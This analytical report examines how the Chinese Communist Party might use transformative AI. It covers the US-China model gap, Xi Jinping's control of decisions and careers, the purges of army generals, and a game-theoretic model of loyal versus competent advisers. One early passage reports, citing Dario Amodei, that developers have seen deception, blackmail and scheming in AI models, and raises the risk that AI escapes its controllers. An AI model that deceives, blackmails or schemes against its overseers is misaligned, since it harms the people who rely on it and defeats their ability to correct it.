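# The Chinese Communist Party as a controller of transformative AI

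## What it would mean for the Party to control transformative AI

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949. It has just over 100 million members, allows no organised rival, and directs the government, the courts and the army. It also directs Chinese companies to varying degrees, and some of them now build artificial intelligence (AI) models that rank among the best in the world.

If AI became far more powerful than it is today, did what its owner wanted, and belonged to the Party, how would the Party use it at home and abroad? Much American writing on AI assumes the answer is grim. The forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written by a citizen of neither country, complains that prominent advocates of winning the AI race treat the superiority of an American-controlled system as an axiom, and asks whether anyone has written down a justification. (CCP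 is the Party, USG is the United States government, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.)

### What such power would include

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy, warfare and government on the scale of the industrial revolution or more. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, gives one of the more detailed descriptions of what it might look like. Amodei heads Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers. What he calls "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, including biology, engineering and programming. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and giving instructions to people, and it would work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and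 laboratory equipment. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each thinking at ten to a hundred times human speed.

Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and lists what a national security adviser ought to worry about. One worry is that a dictator might have built the country and might use it to gain dominant power over everyone else.

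A state could use those copies for research on medicines and materials, and equally on missiles, cyberattacks and the next generation of AI. It could also use them for police work, since cameras and phones already record far more than any police force can watch or read, and an AI with millions of copies could go through all of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools of repression that Amodei fears: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda fitted to the individual, and strategic advice to the ruler. AI could also strengthen a ruler's control over ordinary administration. Tax assessment, permits, court files, censorship and the inspection of local governments all need large human staffs today. A ruler with transformative AI could do most of this work without those staffs, and so would not depend on their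 willingness to do it.

Aligned AI is AI that reliably does what its controller intends, whether or not the intention is good. A system that ran a labour camp exactly as ordered would count as aligned. Asking what the Party would do with aligned AI assumes that the AI doesn't escape everyone's control, which is a large assumption. Amodei reports that developers have already seen deception, blackmail and scheming in their models, and describes training as closer to growing something than to building it. One commenter under the forum post argues that we should ask whether a country's laboratories are likely to produce an obedient superintelligence before asking what its leaders would do with one, and thinks that Chinese laboratories have given the first question less thought than American ones. The objection is fair, but it concerns a different risk, because the owner's character matters much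 less if alignment fails.

A decisive advantage is a lead in AI large enough that no rival, foreign or domestic, could stop its holder. How a lead in software would become decisive is disputed. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal edge on a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics should be left out of the analysis. These are good questions about a contest between great powers, but they matter less inside China, where the Party has no organised opponent with factories or allies of its own. AI that fell well short of giving the Party dominance over the United States could still remove most of the remaining checks on it at home.

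Lock-in is a state of affairs that nobody, inside or outside, can change once it is established. Dictatorships have so far ended through defeat in war, revolt, economic failure, splits at the top or the death of the ruler. A government that could foresee every revolt and needed no human soldiers would no longer be vulnerable to several of these. A bad outcome under transformative AI might therefore last longer than earlier tyrannies, even if it resembled them in every other way.

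### The Party and its leaders

The Party was founded in 1921 and came to power by winning a civil war. Political scientists call the system it built a party-state, in which Party bodies direct the government, the courts, the army and, less uniformly, firms. The People's Liberation Army is formally the Party's army, and the chairman of the Central Military Commission commands it. Xi Jinping currently holds that post and is also the Party's general secretary and the country's president.

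Five men have led China for most of the period since 1949. Mao Zedong ruled until his death in 1976, through the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the violence of the Cultural Revolution. Deng Xiaoping, dominant from 1978, allowed markets and foreign investment while keeping the Party's monopoly on power, and in 1989 had the army crush the protests in Beijing. Jiang Zemin and then Hu Jintao had less personal authority than Deng, and each handed his office to a successor. Xi Jinping took over in 2012. He had the two-term limit on the presidency removed from the constitution in 2018 and began a third term as general secretary in 2022. Any forecast depends a good deal on how much he now decides personally and how much the bodies around him decide.

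### How close Chinese models are

The scenario is worth taking seriously because Chinese developers are not many years behind the leading ones. A measurement from early December 2026 puts the gap at about three months on general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with the best publicly available proprietary models. It takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and finds the day a proprietary model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until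 a stronger open model appears.

Other measurements differ. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a slightly later assessment from the British government's AI Security Institute, dated 8 December, covers only hacking skills. It found Moonshot's model about level with an Anthropic model of June 2026. In July the institute had estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months on such tasks, and its December results suggested that the gap had broadly held. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range from four to fourteen; its data run to about the start of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded instead that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed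 almost completely". Rankings in late October appeared to support that view. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model had just scored 55 on another index from the same firm, Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three leading American models at 53.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from the first half of 2026, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. An estimate of three months is therefore more likely too low than too high.

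Most of these figures compare models that the public can use, and the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, and his count leaves out any Chinese model whose weights are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot measure the true gap between the two countries' best systems. Most of the evidence fits an American lead of several months.

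The value of a lead of that size depends on how fast the field moves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was now helping to build its successors. If that process compounds, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large one, which would favour whoever was ahead. At present that is not China. For the Party to gain a decisive advantage over the whole world, Chinese developers would have to overtake American developers, or American developers would have to stop.

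A less dramatic scenario requires only that present trends continue. Chinese laboratories would then build whatever American laboratories build, some months later. A commenter under the forum post similarly argues that people seldom face a choice between AGI in America and AGI in China, and more often choose between a longer and a shorter delay with AGI in both countries. The Party would have transformative AI, but so would its foreign rivals, which would constrain it much more abroad than at home. Observers disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build human-level AI at all.

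### Reasoning from the record to a future with more power

Nobody has observed a government with transformative AI, so any forecast has to start from what the Party has done and written without it. Forecasting from that record is difficult for three reasons.

The Party has always acted under constraints. Rivals with nuclear weapons and strong navies limited what it could do abroad, and at home it was short of money, trained officials and reliable information. It also relied on people to carry out its orders, and they could refuse, delay or lie about the results. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The leadership sent the army in without him, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. His refusal did not save the demonstrators, but a leader who gives such an order has to consider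 that many people might refuse it, which would not be a concern with weapons that reliably obey.

Where the Party held back in the past, it may have lacked the means to go further, in which case more power would end the restraint. Where it did great harm, the cause may have been ignorance or poverty, which AI might cure. During the Great Leap Forward, for example, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. The same episode can support a hopeful or a bleak forecast, depending on how much one attributes to the leaders' aims and how much to their lack of knowledge or means. The closest precedents for a Party in control of transformative AI are cases in which it met little resistance and had money and technology to spare.

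The people in charge may also change. Xi is 73. His successor could differ from him as much as Deng differed from Mao, and Deng reversed most of Mao's economic policy while the Party stayed in power. A forecast based on Xi's character could be out of date within a few years, but one based on the Party's institutions may understate how much a single leader can change them. Lock-in would preserve the aims of whoever was in office at the time, so its timing is critical. A commenter on the forum post argues that this favours the United States, because elections will give it a couple of chances to change direction before the long-term future is settled, while China may get none. The Party can change direction too, as it did after 1978, but only after Mao had died. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, the Party's leaders may stay in office longer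 than any of their predecessors.

AI may change the government's incentives, and this is the hardest difficulty because knowing more about the past does little to reduce it. A government that lives off its people's work has a practical reason to keep them fed, schooled and healthy. That reason weakens once machines do the work and the fighting. Officials who answer citizens' complaints do so partly because complaints give early warning of unrest, and a state that could detect unrest by other means would have less need to listen. But AI could also make the government milder, since great wealth would make generosity easier to afford, and rulers whom nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from a critic or a street protest. They might relax, or they might equally go on repressing out of habit or conviction, using a fraction of the resources it once took. On foreign policy, Bauschard asks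 how China would react if the United States came close to an overwhelming advantage. It is just as awkward to ask how the United States would react if China came close, since a Party that expected a desperate response from Washington might act before it came.

No single kind of evidence overcomes all three difficulties, so it makes sense to use several kinds with different weaknesses. The Party's rules and its record of promoting and purging officials help show who would give the orders. Its doctrine and declared goals show what leaders tell their subordinates to want, though official texts also serve to impress and to discipline. Major episodes of its rule, including a famine, a long economic boom and a pandemic, show how it behaved when the stakes were high and where its information failed. Leaked police files from Xinjiang and court records from Hong Kong document what it did to people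 who could not resist, in more detail than the leadership meant to publish. Field experiments and surveys test whether officials respond to citizens and whether citizens' expressed support is sincere. The Party's present use of AI is the closest evidence to direct observation, though the AI is much less powerful. Finally, the report considers published arguments about a future under Party-controlled AI, whose strength depends on the evidence behind them.

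## How the Party makes decisions and how far they depend on Xi Jinping

On paper, the Party's highest authority is a national congress of some 2,300 delegates, which meets for about a week every five years. The congress elects the Central Committee, which has about 200 full members and 170 alternates. The Central Committee elects the general secretary, the Politburo (24 people after the 2022 congress) and the Politburo Standing Committee, the group at the very top, which has had seven members since 2012. Between congresses, the Central Committee meets in closed sessions called plenums, typically seven in a five-year term, according to the news agency AP.

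In practice, the leaders settle the lists of names beforehand and the delegates approve them. The Central Committee, with 370 people meeting for a few days a year, cannot run a country, so the Politburo and its Standing Committee act in its name.

The Party follows democratic centralism, a principle it took from Lenin. Under its constitution, the minority submits to the majority, lower bodies obey higher ones, and every member obeys the Central Committee. Members may argue before a decision is made. Afterwards, those who disagree may keep their opinion and report it to higher bodies, but they must carry out the decision. The constitution also requires collective leadership and forbids personality cults. It gives the general secretary few powers beyond convening the Politburo and its Standing Committee and presiding over the Party's secretariat. Xi's power over his colleagues comes mostly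 from his control of careers and of the army, rather than from these formal powers.

### Careers and the army

The Party decides who fills the country's important posts. Political scientists call this system the nomenklatura, the Soviet term for the list of posts that the Party reserves the right to fill. According to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026), the Party's Central Organization Department manages roughly 3,000 officials in the Party, ministries, provincial governments, state-owned companies and universities. Lower Party committees manage the posts below them, so an official's next job depends on the level above him and hardly at all on the people he governs.

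The department's power over appointments extends partly into technology. Asia Society's *Technology* (2024), a guide to the bodies that make Chinese technology policy, notes that the department appoints the presidents and Party secretaries of four elite engineering universities under the industry ministry. Private companies choose their own managers, but the state has other ways to influence them. For instance, the internet regulator controls a fund with small "golden shares" in firms such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

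The Party commands the army through the Central Military Commission, which is formally two bodies, one of the Party and one of the state, with the same members. Its chairman has overall responsibility, so it does not decide by majority vote. Deng Xiaoping dominated Chinese politics in the 1980s as its chairman, without ever being general secretary. Jiang Zemin remained chairman for two years after Hu Jintao succeeded him as general secretary in 2002. Xi took over both posts at once in 2012. *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reported that, after the recent purges, only Xi and one general remain active on the seven-member commission. If AI weapons came under the same command, Xi would not need a formal vote to order their use.

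### From a briefing to a binding instruction

Victor Shih is a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who collects biographical data on the Chinese elite. In *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, he told the podcaster Patel how the system works day to day. Internet policy is a good case to follow from top to bottom, because there is public evidence of several of its steps.

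Before a meeting, staff give Xi a briefing book that sets out the subject and the policy options he has to choose from. Shih assumes that he sometimes consults others first. The meeting is usually of a central commission, a Party body that sets policy across ministries in one field. (Many of these bodies were formerly leading small groups, and Shih still uses that name.) Xi also takes up subjects in the Politburo's study sessions, where an outside academic or government expert leads the discussion. The session on 28 November 2025 was about the governance of cyberspace, and Xi gave a speech calling for better long-term mechanisms, according to CSIS's *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. People who have lectured at such sessions told Shih that the leaders know the lecture in advance but that the questions afterwards are real. Shih says that Xi's remarks at the end become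 policy.

Xi can give instructions to a meeting without attending it. At a cybersecurity meeting in July 2023, the most senior official present was Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who read out a directive from Xi, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say*.

The commission's office then turns the instruction into rules. For the internet, that office is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also the national regulator and can act fast. In mid-2021, after the ride-hailing company DiDi had sold shares in New York, the agency declared that the sale had needed a prior security review. It then blocked DiDi's app and stopped the company from registering new users. DiDi eventually left the New York exchange.

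Most other policies need local governments to carry them out and pay for them. Patel says local and provincial governments account for about 85 percent of Chinese government spending, compared with about half in the United States. Shih thinks this figure makes China look more decentralised than it is. Since 1994 the central government has collected the most valuable taxes, and it returns money to the provinces on condition that they spend it as Beijing wants. Land sales gave them some independent income until the central government, in Shih's words, "killed the land market in 2022".

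### Why nobody argues in the commissions

Shih's main argument is that Xi meets less dissent because he moved much of the Standing Committee's decision-making into commissions, where most members rank below him. When the Standing Committee made most decisions, its members were nominally equal, and they debated and at times overturned the general secretary's position. The highest-ranking member always chairs a commission, and apart from perhaps one colleague of similar standing, such as the premier, the others are vice premiers, ministers or provincial governors, who will not dispute a policy with Xi. Politburo members once had some autonomy in their own fields, but Shih says they have lost it because a member who delays something Xi wants risks a purge.

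The account is plausible and fits the public record of who chairs which bodies. It is still an inference, because the Party publishes no minutes. Shih also partly concedes a simpler explanation when he adds that even the one colleague of equal rank would not dare to disagree with Xi. If fear of Xi is enough to silence an equal, the commissions may be more a result of his dominance than a cause of it, and a successor who chaired them might not be feared in the same way.

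The arrangement also gives Xi a heavy workload. Shih estimates that Xi and his colleagues spend about 270 days a year in policy meetings. In his third term, Xi has begun to let others chair some commissions. Premier Li Qiang heads the finance commission, and Cai has taken over the cyberspace commission, the first such post that Xi has given to someone else since 2012. The South China Morning Post's sources added that the chain of command had not changed and that Cai still answers to Xi. Delegating in this way saves Xi time without giving anyone a power base from which to oppose him.

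### What still slows him down

Under Xi, disputes between agencies tend to add to the centre's power, because someone has to settle them. The leader matters less in the older account by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, who described policy in the 1980s as the outcome of bargaining among ministries and provinces that could each obstruct the others. There is still plenty of evidence of such friction. The police ministry runs a cybersecurity certification scheme that overlaps with the work of the Cyberspace Administration, and in 2023 a new data agency took over the economic side of data policy from the same regulator.

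Shih believes that Chinese leaders listen to experts more consistently than American leaders do, but that interest groups know this and put forward their own experts. Xi then hears conflicting advice and makes what Shih calls a "gut call". Leaders also overrule experts for political reasons even when they accept that the experts are right, as Shih says they did over foreign vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic.

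The strongest evidence for limits on Xi comes from the provinces. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that Xi controls the political centre but remains frustrated with local officials, who "often feign compliance or remain passive". Xi himself warned in January 2026 against "two-faced" people who praise the Central Committee's orders and then do as they please. Stricter discipline may make this worse. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich points out that officials now face punishment both for mistakes and for doing nothing, so they document everything and report the numbers their superiors want.

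All of this limits what Xi hears and how fully county offices carry out orders, but it gives nobody the power to stop him once he has decided. *Looking Ahead to China's 20th Party Congress* (Cunningham, 2022) stressed the constraints on Xi before that year's congress, but he left the congress with a third term and a Standing Committee of close allies. An AI system that checked every county's figures against satellite images, payments and camera footage would make it much harder for local officials to fake compliance, but it would not make the people around Xi any freer to contradict him.

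### How collective leadership ended

After Mao's death, the Party vowed in the late 1970s never again to let one person hold a position as supreme as his, according to Inside Story, an Australian magazine. The state constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive terms. Other limits were customs. From 2002, leaders who were 68 or older at the time of a Party congress left the Standing Committee. Future general secretaries joined the committee at least five years before taking over, as Hu did in 1992 and Xi in 2007.

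Xi undid these restraints one at a time. In October 2016 a plenum named him the "core" of the leadership, a title that Deng had given to Mao, himself and Jiang, and that Hu never held. At the 2017 congress Xi promoted no obvious heir, ignoring a precedent that Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* rightly calls "nascent", since the Party had barely begun to follow it. In March 2018 the national legislature voted 2,958 to two, with three abstentions, to lift the presidential term limit. The more important office of general secretary never had a written limit, so Xi could take a third term without a rule change, though at 69 he was past the customary retirement age.

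CSIS's *After Xi*, written by Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette before Xi's third term, argues that he secured his authority by dismantling power-sharing norms that had developed since the 1980s. Those norms may never have been very solid. Deng and other retired elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, with little regard for formal procedure. Only the handover from Hu Jintao to Xi in 2012 passed on the Party and the army together and on schedule. On this reading, Xi broke a custom about two decades old and returned the Party to an older pattern in which personal standing matters more than written rules. Either way, the Party's rules did not stop a determined leader from establishing personalized rule, in which decisions and careers depend more on one person than on collective bodies. There is little reason to expect them to stop a leader who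 also had transformative AI.

### A fourth term and no heir

At the end of October 2026, a plenum set the next Party congress for the second half of 2027, when most observers expect Xi to take a fourth term. Wu (2025), in *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, sees no serious challenge to his leadership and dismisses the recurrent rumours that rivals will force him to resign. Czin (2025), in *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term*, says the open question is whether Xi will name an heir. He has not yet done so, and Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), published the day the plenum closed, reports that he is preparing for the new term without one.

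Xi has reason to be reluctant to name a successor. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told The New York Times that it would be incredibly difficult for Xi to signal a successor without undermining his own power (*In China, a forbidden question looms, who leads after Xi?*). Shih adds that the successors Mao and Stalin chose came to bad ends. He thinks a trusted go-between who could never take the top job, such as Xi's wife or daughter, might steady a transition, but he expects the next one to be rougher than the one after Mao's death in 1976. The veterans who decided the outcome then had known each other for decades, whereas many of today's Politburo members have little reason to trust one another. Shih suspects this is deliberate.

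A full fourth term would last until 2032, when Xi would be 79. If transformative AI arrives within about five years, as Amodei and others expect, Xi will most likely decide how the Party uses it. If he died or fell ill during those years, contenders in an open succession struggle would also be fighting for control of the country's most powerful technology.

### Who would hold authority over advanced AI

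No single body is in charge of AI. Besides the Central Military Commission, four Party commissions can claim authority over it. The names of the heads below come from Asia Society's guide and news reports since 2023.

| Commission | Head | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology | Ding Xuexiang | Major research projects, national laboratories |
| Cyberspace Affairs | Cai Qi | Online content, data, rules for chatbots |
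| Military-Civil Fusion Development | Xi Jinping | Military use of civilian technology |
| Comprehensively Deepening Reforms | Xi Jinping | Large changes to the economic and research system |

Ding would probably run a national AI programme from day to day. He is executive vice premier and a member of the Standing Committee, and Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) named him as the commission's director in January. His technical training is in metal forging. He worked directly under Xi for only a year, in Shanghai, and then rose quickly, becoming second in command of Xi's personal office in 2013 and later its head. Shih cannot fully explain why Xi trusts him, but guesses that Ding had supplied Xi with information about other leaders in Shanghai. Shih still ranks Ding in the top quarter of the leadership as a person to put in charge of AI. Ding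 has argued in public that AI needs brakes. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reported that in October he discussed the development and governance of AI with the university advisory board, which Tim Cook chairs.

Cai may matter as much. He ranks fifth in the Party, controls propaganda and the internet, and in June took over the school that trains senior officials (Ma 2026, *Xi Jinping's 'chief of staff' Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm*). Shih expects AI to stay with the cyberspace commission because the Party cares most about the security side of AI, and doubts that the Party will set up a separate body for AGI. A crash programme might change that, because it would need chips, land and electricity on a scale that involves the state planning agency and other vice premiers. Xi would have to divide the work among them or give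 all of it to Ding by decree.

Shih thinks Xi cares a great deal about beating the United States in technology but is unsure how well Xi understands the details. Xi's choice on AI might therefore depend heavily on who writes his briefing, and that person can't be identified from an organisation chart.

The charts are unreliable even about formal posts. The Party founded the science and technology commission in March 2023, but outsiders learned who led it only in June 2024, when state media mentioned Ding's title in a conference report, according to Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. Cai ran the cyberspace commission for most of a year before a newspaper found out. Even Shih told Patel that Xi still headed that commission and that Ding ran its office. The South China Morning Post had already named Cai as the commission's head, and Trivium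 China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026) names Zhuang Rongwen as the office's chief.

Motives are even harder to read from outside. Shanaz (2026) describes two theories based on the same purges and reshuffles, one that Xi is losing control and another that he has crushed all opposition. The second fits better with the term he is about to win, but a leader who is secure in office can still be poorly informed or poorly obeyed. If Beijing put someone in charge of a secret programme to build AGI, the rest of the world might not learn who it was for a year or more.

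## Purges of officials and generals under Xi Jinping

Xi's control over careers includes the power to end them, which he has used on a very large scale. He began an anti-corruption campaign when he took office in late 2012. By October 2026 the Party's inspectors had opened 8.1 million cases and disciplined 7.9 million people, according to Associated Press' *China's plenum backs tighter party discipline, a priority for Xi* (2026). Those disciplined include more than 960 senior officials. The lightest penalty is a warning, so far fewer people lost their jobs or went to prison.

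Xi has purged the army in two waves. In his first five years he removed two former vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission and two of its sitting members. The second wave began around 2023 and went much further.

### Counting the missing generals

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, keeps a database of the second wave. It covers only generals, lieutenant generals and their naval equivalents, because public information on lower ranks is too thin. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) uses the database to count 36 officers officially purged between 2022 and February 2026, and another 65 who were missing or possibly purged. These two groups include 41 of the 47 officers who held the top rank in 2022 or reached it later. Of those 41, Xi himself had promoted 29 to that rank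 since 2020, out of 35 such promotions in total.

The figure of 101 is less certain than the figure of 36 because the researchers put an officer on the longer list if he missed meetings he should have attended, and some absent officers come back. Wang Qiang, who ran the Central Theater Command, disappeared and reappeared before Xi replaced him. But investigations can take up to a year, and later events suggest that many of the absent officers had been purged. In June, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (Zhang, 2026) reported six more removals, and the Central Committee confirmed more in October.

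### The fall of Zhang Youxia

General Zhang Youxia was the army's most senior officer, a member of the Politburo and one of the few Chinese commanders who had fought in a war. His family and Xi's had been close for decades, and observers regarded him as Xi's closest military ally. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation into him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The army's newspaper accused them of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman of the military commission.

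The formal steps against Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli took nine months. The legislature's standing committee removed both men from the state's military commission on 28 August, and the Politburo expelled them from the Party on 21 September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports the official findings that they had formed self-serving cliques, been disloyal and dishonest to the Party, and taken huge bribes in return for promotions. Military prosecutors now have the case. The political scientist Thomas Christensen, writing in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026), mentions a further accusation, absent from Xinhua's summary of the findings, that Zhang passed nuclear secrets to the CIA. He thinks it is probably false but useful, since no officer can complain about the removal of a traitor.

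The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October, attended by 279 of the 376 full and alternate members the Party congress elected in 2022. The meeting confirmed 33 expulsions from the Party, according to NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026). The newspaper Sing Tao's (星島日報) *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026) lists 34 people who lost their Central Committee seats, 16 of them military officers. The civilians include Liu Jianchao, once a likely foreign minister, Jin Zhuanglong, a former industry minister, and Yuan Jie and Yu Jianfeng, who had run state missile and nuclear companies.

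General Zhang Shengmin, the only officer still serving with Xi on the military commission, joined the Politburo at the meeting. He had overseen the investigations of his colleagues, and had spent his career in discipline and personnel rather than commanding troops.

The Party presents the purges as a success. The meeting's official statement, Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), credits Xi with removing serious hidden dangers from the Party, the state and the military. It describes the Party's "self-reform" and the people's oversight of government as the two answers to the old cycle in which Chinese regimes rise and fall. The argument for self-reform is a serious one, because other communist parties did decay and collapse, and a ruling party without competitive elections or a free press has few ways besides purges to remove corrupt officials.

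### Why an able subordinate is dangerous

A capable adviser can warn a ruler of a plot, but he can also judge better than a less capable one whether the plot will succeed. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin developed this observation into a theory in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. Gehlbach, a political scientist who is extending their work, describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Egorov and Sonin give a later version in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023).

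In that model a ruler faces a challenger and is vulnerable with probability q, but he does not know whether he is. He can take a strong measure, which keeps him in power at some loss to himself, or do nothing, in which case he falls if he is vulnerable. To find out, he appoints a lieutenant of competence θ, a number between 0 and 1. If the ruler is vulnerable, the lieutenant always sees a warning. If the ruler is safe, the lieutenant recognises this with probability θ and otherwise gets a false alarm.

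A lieutenant who sees a warning can pass it on and collect his wage, w. He can also hide it. If the ruler then falls, the challenger pays the lieutenant a reward, R. If the ruler was safe all along, he survives and inflicts a punishment, π. Everything depends on how likely the warning is to be genuine, which by Bayes' rule is

p = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − θ)).

A lieutenant gains more from betraying the leader than from staying loyal when pR − (1 − p)π > w, where p is the probability that the betrayal succeeds, R is the reward if it does, π is the penalty if it fails, and w is the payoff from loyalty. Equivalently, R must exceed (w + (1 − p)π) / p. A more competent lieutenant has a higher p, so a smaller reward is enough to make betrayal worthwhile.

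Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five and follows the advice he gets. Suppose the wage is 1, the punishment is 4, and the challenger's reward is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with an average of 5.

| Competence (θ) | Chance that a warning is genuine | Reward above which he betrays | Chance that the ruler falls | Chance of a needless costly measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
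| 1 | 100% | 1 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 11 | 2% | 36% |
| 0 | 20% | 21 | 0.3% | 79% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The perfect adviser never wastes the ruler's money, but he is by far the most likely to bring him down because he knows when treason is safe. The useless adviser never knows this, so he stays loyal, and a ruler who mainly wants to survive will accept a good deal of bad policy in return for that loyalty.

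Egorov and Sonin add that repression makes the problem worse over time. A ruler who has jailed his opponents can expect harsher treatment if he loses power, so he becomes more afraid of losing it and picks even less competent advisers. They predict that a dictator may start out with brilliant advisers and end up with loyal mediocrities who cannot stop him from making a disastrous mistake. They acknowledge exceptions, such as Francisco Franco, who brought able economic reformers into the Spanish government two decades into his rule.

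Victor Shih's book *Coalitions of the Weak* describes a related strategy, which he explained to Marquis in *Victor Shih on ‘coalitions of the weak’ and how China is ruled*. No dictator can rule alone, Shih says, but in a well-organised regime the people at the top need not be strong, because lower ranks will obey an order no matter who signs it. Late in life, Mao therefore filled high posts with people who could not replace him. Some were junior propaganda writers with no followers. Others were generals from an army that had split from the Party's main force in the 1930s, who remained open to the charge of treason for the rest of their careers. The drawback, Shih says in UC San Diego's *Coalitions of the Weak*, is that weak officials do not dare to build up their agencies or pursue their own policies, and sometimes carry out the dictator's orders only on paper.

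Shih did not think Xi had reached this stage in 2022. Most of the men Xi promoted that year had large networks of their own that overlapped with his. Shih named two leaders with small networks, including Ding Xuexiang, who now heads the Party's science and technology commission. He expected any coalition of the weak to appear at the congress of 2027 or the one after it. In the army the change has come sooner. Zhang Youxia had experience, prestige and a following, while Zhang Shengmin has little operational experience.

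### What the purges are for

If corruption were the main reason, the purge should have hit hardest where officers handled the most money, and to some extent it did. All four past commanders of the Rocket Force, which buys and operates China's missiles, have been purged, and investigators have found corruption in its procurement going back to 2015. Christensen nevertheless calls the corruption charge a red herring, because the whole army has long been corrupt and everyone near the top has paid, taken or tolerated bribes. An honest clean-up of such an army would also remove almost everyone, which weakens his argument. But corruption alone does not explain why the charges emphasize loyalty and Xi's authority.

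The accusation about cliques fits a factional struggle, and ISDP's *China's Anti-Corruption Campaign in the PLA* lists factional competition among the causes. But Xi removed both He Weidong, whom he had promoted past the usual grades to vice chairman, and Zhang Youxia, an old friend of his family. No group of officers has visibly taken over from them, as a winning faction would be expected to.

Xi has removed people with independent followings, including friends, and has trusted investigators more than commanders, as a leader who feared for his position would. PTI's *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026) reports that an editorial in the army's newspaper justified the expulsions in much the same terms. Succession may add to the fear. Jiang Zemin's two extra years as military chairman prolonged his influence, and Xi may want generals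 who will still owe their careers to him after he retires.

Preparation for war is the hardest explanation to judge because it predicts different things in the short and long term. Taylor Fravel of MIT estimates that the purges have affected about 52 percent of 176 senior posts, and he takes that scale as a sign that Xi is dissatisfied with the army's performance. Joel Wuthnow of the National Defense University expects younger, better-educated commanders to make the army more dangerous by the 2030s. But a leader who planned to attack soon would hardly have left the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, without a commander for nine months of 2025. Neil Thomas told NPR that Xi is unlikely to risk force until he feels more comfortable with the Party he leads.

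Xi's record of purges best fits a mix of fear for his position and anger at poor performance. These motives are hard to separate because he may have seen slow progress on his military goals as disloyalty. Corruption gives him grounds to remove almost anyone he chooses.

### Effects on officials and on the army

Like Mittelstaedt, Thomas expects stricter discipline to make local officials more cautious. He adds that they may experiment less, which is the opposite of what Xi intends. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, though Xi's complaints about "pointless formalities" suggest that he sees the problem too.

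The evidence on the army is more concrete. In 2024 it began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of an event that had angered Beijing. In 2025 it took 19 days to begin the April exercise and 12 to begin the December one. The April exercise was also poorly organised, and the command did not announce the exercise's name until the second day. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025, and none of the six involved more than one service. The samples are small, and political considerations could explain the delays. The December exercise, held a week after Xi had appointed a new theatre commander, went much better.

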